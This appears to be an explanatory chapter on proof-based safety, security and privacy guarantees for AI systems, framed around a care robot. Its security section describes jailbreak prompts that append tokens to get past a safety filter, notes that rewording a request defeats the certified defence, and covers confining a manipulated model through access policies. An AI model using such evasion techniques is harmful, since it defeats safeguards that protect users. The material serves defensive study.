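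Current image networks are a long way from this result. The best CIFAR-10 network in Kaulen's benchmark had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, which leaves about a third of its test pictures without a certified correct classification, though telling ten kinds of object apart may be harder than detecting a fall. A team that needs a proof might do better with a detector that reads a few numbers, such as the height of the person's head and how fast it is dropping. Such a detector would be closer to ACAS Xu than to an image classifier, but the team would still need statistical evidence for the component that measures those numbers.

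## Security: what can be proved against an attacker

A low average failure rate offers little protection against an attacker, who can look for the rare inputs that cause a failure. A security proof has to cover everything the attacker might do, so it starts from a threat model, which is the engineers' assumptions about what an attacker knows and can change. The proof holds only for attackers who fit them.

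### Choosing the attacker

A care robot could face different kinds of attack, and each needs its own proof. A visitor might attack the model's decisions by taping a pattern to the wall so that the detector misses falls. A stranger might attack the software around the model by sending a malformed picture file that crashes the program that opens it. The company behind the robot's voice assistant might change which language model is running, replacing the one that passed a safety evaluation with a cheaper one.

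In the threat model of *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving which model answered a request, the attacker is the provider. It holds the model's weights, every key and all the users' data, and it may choose malicious settings and collude with customers. It may also discard a proof and try again, and the analysis allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service. Retries matter because a cheat with a one-in-a-million chance of passing would probably succeed within a few million attempts. Song also lists attacks that the design does not address, such as false information from an outside tool.

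Proofs of local robustness hold even against an attacker who has copied the whole network, because they cover every input within a stated distance of the original. Their weak point is that an attacker can exceed that distance, for example by putting tape on an object the network has to recognize.

### Randomized smoothing

The exact verifiers in the yearly competition struggle with many large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it only needs to run the network, whatever its size or structure. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the robustness guarantee that most later work builds on.

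The engineer makes many copies of a picture x and adds random Gaussian noise to every number in each copy. She then runs the network f on all the copies and takes a majority vote. This produces a new classifier g, whose answer is the class that f is most likely to give under noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If an attacker changes the picture by δ, the noisy copies cluster around x + δ instead of x. When δ is small compared with σ, the two clusters overlap so much that most copies could have come from either picture, which limits how far the vote can shift.

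Suppose the top class has a probability of at least p. In the worst case, all the copies on which the network gives another answer lie on the side towards which the attacker pushes the picture. The top class then keeps a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The general result uses a lower bound p_A for the top class and an upper bound p_B for any other class. The vote cannot change within the radius

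R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If σ is 0.5, the top class has a probability of at least 0.9, and all other classes together have at most 0.1, then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If the attacker changes the picture by 0.3, the probability of "fall" drops from 90% to 75% at worst. A change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, and beyond that the theorem no longer rules out a different answer.

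Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate them from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies produce the answer "fall", the true probability is, with 99.9% confidence, at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9. A larger radius would need more copies or more noise, and more noise makes the pictures harder to recognise. The theorem is proven, but each certificate also depends on an estimate that has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong.

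The certificate also applies only to the vote, not to the original detector. A manufacturer that certifies the vote but ships the detector without it, to make the robot respond faster, has changed M in Wing's formula, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71% by using an image-generation model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The remaining 29% of the test pictures had no certified correct answer.

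These percentages are not directly comparable with the 66.04% that the best CIFAR-10 network achieved in the 2026 verification competition. The attacker in that competition could change each of a picture's 3,072 numbers by up to 2/255, which moves the picture a Euclidean distance of at most (2/255) × √3,072, or about 0.43. A smoothing certificate with a radius of 0.64 would cover every such change and many others. The photographs and classes also differ, so a buyer comparing certified accuracies needs to know the dataset and the attacker as well as the percentage.

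### Why pixels say little about tape or words

A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker who changes every number equally can move each one by only 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Changes that a person would barely notice can be much larger than the radius. Lowering every number by 0.05, as a slightly dimmer lamp might, moves the picture by about 19, or 30 times that radius. A piece of tape that covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each of their numbers by 0.5 moves it by about 43. The certificate covers neither change, although the detector might still handle both correctly. To make a claim about tape, the engineers would need a threat model that describes its size, position and colours.

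Text has no such built-in distance. An attacker can replace a word but can't change it by 0.01, and two prompts with the same meaning may have no words in common. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the attacker by what they can add to a prompt. In the simplest version, the attacker appends up to d tokens (words or parts of words) to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The defence runs the filter on the whole prompt and on copies with the last one, two, and up to d tokens removed. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these as harmful.

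If the attacker adds 12 tokens and d is 20, one of the copies is exactly the original request, so the defence is guaranteed to catch it whenever the filter would have caught the request alone. An attacker can avoid this guarantee by rewording the request, because no copy then matches the original. The extra checks also give the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake.

### The software around the model

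Before the fall detector receives a picture, ordinary software turns the file into pixels. An attacker who can take over that software doesn't need to fool the detector. The usual way to look for weaknesses that would allow this is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic calls modern fuzzers a critical part of the security ecosystem, and warns that language models could at first help attackers more than defenders if developers release them carelessly.

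In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, used Anthropic's Claude model to prove that parts of widely used libraries cannot crash. According to RBC-Ukraine, citing Interesting Engineering, the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. An entry point is a place where a program passes data into a library.

Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test identifies the function to call and the kind of data to give it, so Claude could turn it into a specification that the function doesn't crash on any input that meets the stated conditions. Claude then wrote proofs about the compiled RISC-V machine code, and Rocq, a separate proof checker, confirmed them. Because the proofs are about machine code, they don't depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly. People don't have to trust Claude's reasoning either,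 but they still have to trust Rocq, the specifications, and the mathematical description of the processor and operating system.

The work uncovered defects that ordinary testing had missed for years. One was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its allotted memory. For example, a 32-bit counter that cannot represent negative numbers might hold the space left in a buffer. Subtracting 1 from 0 would then give 4,294,967,295, and the program would act as if the buffer had four gigabytes free.

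Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers rarely try inputs that large because they depend on trying many inputs quickly, but a proof covers all inputs. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of file operations. It repaired faulty code and wrote new proofs for the corrected versions.

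Anthropic limits its claim to the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof. So far the proofs cover only single-threaded programs that include all their libraries in one file and run on RISC-V in a simulated Linux environment. Most servers use other processors. Compiling a repaired library for one of them keeps the repair but produces different machine code, which the proof doesn't cover.

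Freedom from crashes is also a weak guarantee, since a login function can accept every password without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes such logic bugs, which researchers found in another Anthropic study. A flaw in the Caliptra security chip's update process could have let the chip run unverified firmware. The researchers also found more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks that programs are safe to run in the kernel.

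The study also measured how much written rules help in finding bugs. The researchers gave another Claude model, Mythos 5, source code containing 21 past bugs. When the model had to work out which rules the software should follow, it found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code and eight by writing informal correctness proofs. When the researchers supplied the rules, it found 20 by review and all 21 by proof. Part of the increase may come from the rules pointing towards the bugs, but the increase also suggests that stating what software should do is valuable even without a machine-checked proof.

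Verified code can also fail because of the software beneath it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of the zlib compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language and proof assistant used to build the library. The proof covered the library's logic but not the runtime.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

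None of these proofs prevents an attacker from manipulating a language model into misusing a tool. Engineers can therefore assume that the attacker controls every decision the model makes, and restrict what those decisions can do. An access policy sets these restrictions by listing who may perform which action on which resource. For the care robot, it could let the voice assistant read the calendar and call the care service but never unlock the front door.

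Whether a policy permits a request is an exact question, so it suits formal verification much better than an AI model's behaviour does. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, is a good example, although it was designed for software in general and its results don't measure the safety of AI agents. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cedar's developers wrote a simple executable model of the language, proved properties of that model, and then used random tests to compare it with the faster code that customers run.

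The proofs exposed four bugs in the component that checks policies for mistakes. The random tests, together with tests of parts that had not been modelled, found another 21, so proving the model correct was not enough to make the production code correct.

A policy also controls what an assistant can access, but not what it uses that access for. If the robot's assistant may send messages to the user's daughter, the policy will allow both a useful reminder and a log of when the user bathes. The developers could block the log by removing the assistant's access to the bathroom sensor, but then the robot could no longer use that sensor to notice a fall.

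### Proving which model answered

An evaluation protects users only if they receive the model that was evaluated. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports considerable interest in proving which version is running, because an auditor's results may no longer apply after a provider modifies the model. Users typically see only text, which can look convincing whichever model wrote it.

Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype, on 2 November 2026 to address this problem. Its Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. After answering a request, the provider produces a proof that anyone can check against the commitment,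 the request and the reply.

The client doesn't have to repeat the model's work. A classic check of matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, shows how this is possible. Suppose a provider claims that AB = C, where

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

Semicolons separate the rows. The last entry of C should be 50. The client picks a random vector r, say (3, 1), and compares A(Br) with Cr instead of multiplying the matrices. The results are (79, 179) and (79, 180), which exposes the error. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion.

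If the provider had known that r would be (1, 0), it could have hidden the error, because the zero cancels the faulty column. It must therefore commit to its answer before r is chosen. To avoid exchanging messages with the client, the provider can derive r from a hash, a digital fingerprint of everything it has already committed to. If each entry of r has about 2⁶⁴ possible values and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime of that size, a wrong product passes with probability about one in 2⁶⁴. FlashProve uses a much more elaborate protocol that also hides the weights, but it too relies on random checks of committed values.

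A passing proof links a reply to the fingerprint. It doesn't show that the fingerprint belongs to the model an auditor evaluated, so the auditor should record the fingerprint and ask for proofs of the replies in the evaluation as well.

### What the FlashProve proof covers

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. The proof applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results can vary slightly with the order of calculations. The model also has to pick the highest-scoring token each time, whereas commercial chatbots often choose among likely tokens at random.

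The integer version can differ from the model that customers use. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top choice at every position. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, cites Anthropic tests in which the integer model's choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If differences occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in 1,100 attempts. A provider that wants to prove its replies would therefore have to serve the integer version or accept a looser check.

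By default, the proof checks only the single token that follows up to 1,024 tokens of text. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but against a looser standard than the model's top choice. Solberg, who developed a competing system, also points out that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply. In the robot's case, "Take one tablet" could pass after someone had removed "but not if you have already taken one today".

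Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists further limits that Anthropic acknowledges. The proof hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time needed to generate it might reveal something about the weights.

### Cost and alternatives

Generating a proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a common program for running language models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. For every ten GPUs that process prompts, a provider would need roughly 720 more to prove everything at the same pace. A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and a client can check it in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests.

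Other designs make different compromises:

| System | What a proof covers | Weights hidden? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | An integer model; one token by default, up to 1,024 tokens of text | Yes | About 72 times prompt processing |
| Sable | An integer model; a whole reply, including random choices and where it stops | No | 41 to 50 times its own inference |
| FlashProve-Next | Random samples of the floating-point computation the provider actually ran | Yes, in the full-reply design | About 103 times inference for a small model |

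Sable suits models whose weights are already public, since about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights. FlashProve-Next addresses the mismatch between the integer model and the deployed one, but its default settings let a provider skip just under half of the computation in each category, or replace just under half of the tokens. A provider that cheats beyond that limit must escape detection in 105 random samples, each with at least a one-half chance of catching it, so it succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, or 2⁻⁴¹ over 2⁶⁴ attempts. Lowering the limit to 10% would require 691 samples in each category and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

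Random audits take less computation than proving every reply, and Song's design currently depends on them to keep overhead manageable. If an auditor demands proofs for a random 1% of replies after the provider has committed to them, the average overhead of a FlashProve-style system falls from 72 times to 0.72 times. A provider that secretly swaps the model for 500 replies then has only a 0.7% chance of escaping every audit, but an attacker who alters a single reply to a single patient has a 99% chance of escaping. Audits at this rate can therefore deter a provider from cutting costs but offer little protection against a targeted attack.

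### From the protocol to the program

FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove three properties of its protocol. Completeness means that an honest provider can produce a valid proof, soundness means that a false claim has a negligible chance of passing, and zero knowledge means that the proof doesn't reveal the weights. However, the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code are separate descriptions of the system, and someone has to compare them by hand. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise they all match.

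The gap matters most in the verifier, the program that accepts or rejects proofs. The formal guarantee covers FlashProve's slow Lean verifier but not its fast C++ one. The two agreed on every test proof, but an attacker would look for a proof on which they differ. A hospital could use the C++ verifier for routine checks and run the Lean verifier whenever a disputed reply might have harmed a patient.

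The prover, the program that generates proofs, has not been formally verified either. A bug in the prover could leak information about the weights or stop an honest provider from producing a valid proof, but it can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, so it makes sense to check the verifier first.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let a bogus proof pass in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Song's project used version 4.29.1. That doesn't make its theorems false, but it is a good reason to recheck them with a corrected version.

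Even if all these protections work, the robot's assistant could still tell its user to take a double dose of her blood pressure tablets. A perfect FlashProve proof would confirm that the approved model wrote the advice, which could help an investigator establish who was responsible, but it would not make the advice safe. Enter.co's *FlashProve* suggests that regulators could use such proofs to make companies serve only approved models. Regulators would still have to decide which models to approve and for what purposes, including whether companies should use any model to give medical advice to people with cognitive impairments.

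## Privacy: proving and auditing a bound on disclosure

A manufacturer could keep every recording from its care robots secure and still disclose something about the people in them. Suppose it trains a fall detector on the recordings and sells it. Neural networks often memorise parts of their training data, so an attacker who studies the detector may be able to tell whether a particular woman's falls were in that data. Removing names from the recordings may not protect her. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for NIST, describe how in 1997 Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in a medical database without names by matching gender, postcode and date of birth against public voter records.

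Differential privacy limits such disclosures by adding random noise to the procedure that produces a result. A randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible results and every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′, meaning datasets that differ only in one person's data. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with her data as without it. Any harm that follows from the result would have been almost as likely if she had never taken part.

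The δ term allows for rare failures, which can include disclosing a person's entire record. Near and Darais describe a procedure that picks one person at random from a dataset of n people and publishes her full record. It satisfies the definition as long as δ is greater than 1/n. With 10,000 homes, a δ of 0.001 would permit it, so developers usually choose a δ far smaller than 1/n.

### Randomized response

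In the simplest example, a care service wants to know how many of its clients have hidden a fall from their families. Each client answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4, using dice or coins that nobody else sees.

Someone who has hidden a fall says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says it with probability 1/4. The larger probability is 3 times the smaller for both "yes" and "no", so e^ε = 3, ε is ln 3 (about 1.1), and δ is 0.

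Suppose an observer thought it 10% likely that a client had hidden a fall, and then hears her say "yes". By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 0.25

The observer can now think it at most 25% likely, because one answer can raise the odds from 1:9 to at most 3:9. The same threefold limit applies to any observer, although one who already had good reason to suspect her starts from higher odds.

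The care service can still estimate the share π of clients who have hidden a fall. The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + π/2, so if 3,000 of 10,000 clients say "yes", the estimate of π is 10%, or 1,000 people. The false answers give this estimate a standard error of about 87 people.

Near and Darais call this the local model, because each person adds noise before anyone else sees her data. In the central model, everyone gives true answers to an organisation, which adds noise only to the total. For the same ε, the standard error would be about 1.3 people instead of 87, but the clients have to trust the organisation, and a thief who copies its database gets the true answers.

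Repeated releases weaken the protection. If two releases use independent noise, their probability ratios multiply, and since e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂), their epsilons add up. Suppose the client answers the same question three times with fresh dice and says "yes" each time. Each answer triples the odds that the true answer is "yes", raising them from 1:9 to 27:9, so the observer may now think "yes" is 75% likely to be true. After ten such answers, the probability would be 99.98%.

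An organisation can therefore set a privacy budget, a limit on the total ε for all uses of a dataset. Ten analyses, each with an ε of 0.1, use up a budget of 1, after which the system must refuse new questions. It can still repeat or process old noisy answers any number of times, because that reveals nothing new about the data.

### Training a model with noise

The usual way to train a neural network privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each round has five steps:

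1. Choose a batch by including each training example with a fixed, small probability.
2. For each example in the batch, calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change each of the model's parameters to reduce its error on that example.
3. Clip each gradient g to a maximum length C by replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
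4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and use the result to update the model.

Without clipping, one unusual example could have a gradient too large for the noise to hide. Choosing each batch at random also helps, since an attacker doesn't know whether a given example was used in a given round.

The developers then calculate the total privacy loss over all rounds. Adding the ε values from each round would give a valid but very pessimistic bound, so they use variants of differential privacy, such as Rényi differential privacy, that track the combined loss more precisely. They can then convert the total back to an ε and a δ.

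Google used DP-SGD to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest open-weight model, at the time of its release, to have been trained privately from the start. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ignoring the negligible δ, an observer who thought it 10% likely that a certain passage was in the training data could raise that estimate to at most about 45%.

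Training took 100,000 rounds with an average batch of about 518,000 passages. The noise in each entry had a standard deviation of about 0.61C, which is comparable to the maximum contribution of one passage, C. An average batch could contribute up to about 518,000C. Large batches take a lot of computation, but they let a model learn what many passages have in common while the noise obscures each passage's contribution.

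Even so, VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy. The FactScore rows in the table come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured what share of the factual claims in the models' output were correct.

| Measure (%) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
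| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| FactScore, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| FactScore, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

VaultGemma's developers compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. Measuring privacy's effect fairly would require training the same model twice, with and without noise.

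The unit of protection matters as much as ε. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one document or one person. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately, so the bound on ε rises to 14 for a short document that appears in seven sequences. That allows a probability ratio of about 1.2 million. The proof gives no useful guarantee to someone whose name appears on thousands of web pages.

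The developers also tried to extract training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never reproduced them, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some text. This is encouraging for people whom the formal guarantee barely covers, but the test covers only one kind of attack.

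### Proving that the code adds the right noise

A differential privacy theorem usually assumes perfect random noise. Ordinary programs store numbers with limited precision, which can violate that assumption. For instance, above about nine quadrillion, the usual 64-bit format can represent only every second whole number, so adding noise of 0.7 leaves the number unchanged. Attackers have exploited subtler versions of this problem.

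de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, present SampCert, a library written in Lean with more than 12,000 lines of proof. It contains algorithms that draw noise from versions of the Laplace and Gaussian distributions restricted to whole numbers. SampCert calculates with exact fractions, so it has no rounding errors, and the proofs show that the algorithms produce exactly the intended probabilities. Other proofs establish the rule for adding privacy losses and the rule that processing a released result costs nothing.

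Verification also made the code faster. The team proved that two algorithms for Laplace noise produce the same distribution, so the program can switch to whichever is faster without affecting privacy. The program's Gaussian sampler ran more than twice as fast as an earlier implementation of the same method.

Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's noise algorithms in its differential privacy products. It had not deployed SampCert's verified code for answering database queries when de Medeiros and colleagues wrote, partly because that code would have been harder to fit into a highly optimised database. The proof therefore covers how Amazon generates noise but not the code that decides how much noise a query needs, so an error in that code could still result in too little noise.

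Some trusted code also remains. Amazon's version is translated from Lean to the language Dafny and then to Python. An alternative needs only 57 lines of unverified C++ but still relies on the operating system for random bytes. Neither rules out timing leaks, where how long a query takes reveals something about the data.

SampCert doesn't cover the training of neural networks. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) comes closer, with a machine-checked privacy analysis of gradient descent with Gaussian noise and random batches. The analysis uses continuous distributions over the real numbers, so a developer would still have to show that a program running on graphics processors behaves like the algorithm in the proof.

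### Attacking the model to measure leakage

A proof gives an upper limit on ε. An auditor can check it by attacking the system and calculating a lower limit on ε from how well the attack works. If the lower limit is above the claimed ε, the claim is false.

The auditor plants a canary, an unusual record such as a mislabelled picture, in the training data for some models and leaves it out for others. An attack then guesses which models had the canary, often by checking whether the model has learned the wrong label. If it correctly detects the canary at rate t and raises a false alarm at rate f, the definition of differential privacy implies

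ε ≥ ln((t − δ) / f)

For randomized response, t is 3/4 and f is 1/4, so the audit gives ln 3, exactly the proved value.

With a trained model, the auditor has to estimate both rates. Suppose the developers claim an ε of 2, and the attack detects the canary in 60% of the models trained on it and falsely detects it in 5% of the others. If these rates were exact, ε would be at least 2.5 (ignoring δ). With 100 models of each kind, though, the auditor can be 95% confident only that ε is at least 1.5, which doesn't contradict the claim. With 1,000 of each, the lower bound rises to about 2.2, which does contradict it.

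Few companies can afford to train 2,000 models. One-run audits therefore train a single model, include or leave out each of many canaries at random, and test how many the attack can identify. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports lower bounds close to the proved upper bounds for several private algorithms. The one-run method in *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reached 63% to 84% of the theoretical limit for DP-SGD when the auditor could observe the training.

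*Let's Ask Gauss* also tested whether audits can find programming errors. In one deliberately faulty program, the noise was set for a clipping limit of C/2 but training clipped at C, so each example could contribute twice as much as the noise allowed for. The audit detected violations that earlier one-run methods missed. *UniAud* (2025) lists wrong noise levels and faulty clipping among the errors that audits can reveal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) cites a correction to a published example program that had a different error, reusing its random keys. A program that reuses a key can add the same noise more than once, which may let an attacker cancel it by subtraction.

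*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the standard privacy proof applies to widely used code. The proof stops at the noisy sum in step 4, whereas many programs go on to step 5 and divide by the batch size. Dividing by a fixed public number reveals nothing, but the actual or expected batch size can depend on whether a person took part.

Suppose every round uses all the records, and there are either 100 or 101 of them. Dividing the noisy sum of gradients by 101 instead of 100 makes the noise about 1% smaller. An attacker who knows the records can subtract their gradients and measure the spread of the remaining noise. With a million parameters, this measurement is accurate to about 0.07%, so the attacker can tell whether the extra record was included.

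Wang and colleagues audited the code of four published methods, three of which use Meta's Opacus library, and found that all four leak more than the standard analysis allows. They had to use small datasets because tight audits of large ones require too much computation. The result also depends on the definition of neighbouring datasets. VaultGemma's analysis replaces a missing sequence with a blank instead of deleting it, which keeps the dataset the same size, so this leak should not arise there.

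### How much to trust an audit

In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that earlier audits of DP-SGD came within about 30% of the proved ε under many threat models. If so, developers can't dismiss a large proved ε as the result of an overly cautious proof. The closest results often assume an unrealistically strong attacker, such as one who can choose the canary's gradient. Some later studies report similar results for attackers who see only the finished model.

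*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) casts doubt on some of these later results. An attack gives each model a score and reports a canary when the score passes a threshold. Two of the published audits tried many thresholds and used the same scores both to choose the one with the highest lower bound and to calculate that bound. The highest bound is partly due to luck, so the stated 95% confidence no longer holds. With 5,000 training runs per audit, the best valid method gave a bound 74% lower when the proved ε was 1, and 12% lower when it was 10. Audits of this kind are therefore much less informative about strong privacy guarantees than about weak ones. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one set of models and calculating the bound on another.

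A low audit result can also mislead. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that drops unusual examples during training. The proved ε stayed the same, but a wide range of audits gave values near 0. The filter removes canaries well, and an audit can't detect a canary that the model never learned from. They accept that the filtered method may really leak less than the theory allows, or that the audits may be missing leakage. Until someone finds out which is true, a reviewer should rely on the proved bound and treat the audit as a check for mistakes.

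### How a correct proof can mislead

Near and Darais list several hazards that remain even when the mathematics is right. (The final version of the guidelines, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), followed in March 2025, and NIST says the changes made the language more precise.)

A large ε may provide little protection. According to the draft, most experts consider an ε of 1 or less strong, but many real systems use values up to 20. At 20, the allowed ratio is about 485 million, so an observer who gave something a one-in-a-million chance could become 99.8% sure of it. Developers are tempted to use larger values because they allow better accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, of only 60% with an ε of about 1 and just over 80% with an ε of about 8, compared with more than 99% without privacy.

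The reported ε also depends on the chosen δ. In the draft's example, the same guarantee has an ε of 1.45 if δ is 10⁻² and 4.39 if δ is 10⁻²⁰. A seller could advertise the smaller number without mentioning its one-in-a-hundred allowance for failure. Buyers can compare the ε of two guarantees fairly only when both use the same δ.

Even a small ε can be meaningless if the unit of protection is wrong. Smart meter data protected one reading at a time might still reveal a household's pattern of electricity use. If a care robot reports night-time bathroom visits with an ε of 0.5 per visit, a user who gets up three times a night makes about 90 visits a month. The bound for her whole month is 45, which is too large to offer meaningful protection. Near and Darais recommend protecting all of one person's data together by default, although this requires more noise, which can reduce accuracy more for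 small groups than for large ones.

It may be unclear whose data a video or text record is. A recording of the user's fall may also show her daughter, and an email by one person may reveal another's illness. A privacy guarantee proved for "one recording" or "one author" can fail to protect those other people.

The proof also covers only the intended release, which is the trained detector. The noise that makes the detector differentially private does not protect the recordings if the manufacturer publishes exact statistics from them or if thieves copy them.

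### The principle beside the bound

In NIST's Privacy Framework, which Near and Darais cite, privacy safeguards values such as autonomy and dignity. Differential privacy protects one part of this by letting people contribute data without much extra risk from the published result. It does not prevent inferences about people. If a differentially private study finds that people who take a certain tablet fall more often, an insurer could raise the premium of everyone who takes it, including people who stayed out of the study. Under the bound, this is not a loss of privacy, because the finding would have been the same without any one person's data.

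The formula also doesn't account for consent. A company could film people secretly, train a model on the video and prove the same ε as a company that had asked everyone first. Near and Darais warn more generally that differential privacy is no excuse for collecting more data than necessary, and that not collecting data is the strongest protection.

Data protection law addresses these questions more directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, and a stated purpose. They must collect no more data than that purpose needs, and people have the right to see the data held about them. A small ε does not show that an organisation has met any of these duties. An engineer who wants to support a privacy claim would therefore benefit from having both a proved bound and a data protection impact assessment, like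 the one EASA accepts.

The proof and the audit cover only the original training. VaultGemma's guarantee protects the text used in that training, but not what people later type into the model. If a care company further trained the model on residents' medical notes without adding noise, the guarantee would not cover those notes either.

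## Resilience: monitoring, fallback and recovery

Proofs and tests before release can't prevent every later failure. The care robot's router will eventually break, a supplier's update may contain a bug, and the user may move to a darker flat. Resilience means keeping behaviour acceptable through a fault, attack or change in conditions, or restoring it soon afterwards. It helps prevent harm because the damage from a failure often depends on how long the failure lasts. An alarm line failure rarely hurts anyone if it lasts thirty seconds, but it might if it lasts all night.

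### Putting a time limit on recovery

"Soon" has to become a number before anyone can check it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use two. A system that violates a property φ must satisfy it again within a time α, and must then keep satisfying it for at least a time β. In signal temporal logic, a language for properties of measurements that change over time, this becomes

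R(φ) = ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

U means "until" and G means "always". The formula is true if φ stays false until some moment within α, and then stays true for β.

For the care robot, φ could be "the alarm line works", with α at 60 seconds and β at 10 minutes. Chen and colleagues score each recovery by its margin, in seconds, against each limit. A line that returns after 40 seconds and then works for 15 minutes scores (20, 300). One that returns after 20 seconds but fails again 8 minutes later scores (40, −120), so it violates the requirement even though it recovered faster.

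Simpler formulas miss part of this. "The line always works" forbids even a one-second outage, which no supplier can promise. "The line works again within 60 seconds" accepts a line that comes back for only one second. Requiring ten unbroken minutes of service that begin within 60 seconds is better, but it still accepts a line that flickers before it settles. Chen and colleagues count only the first recovery, so the flickering line fails.

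They suggest putting "always" in front of the formula to cover every recovery in a period, but taken literally, that is too strict. Just before a second outage, the line is working but will fail within ten minutes, so the formula is false at that moment even if the line has run perfectly for a year. An engineer can avoid this by applying the requirement only while the line is down, written as G(¬φ → R(φ)).

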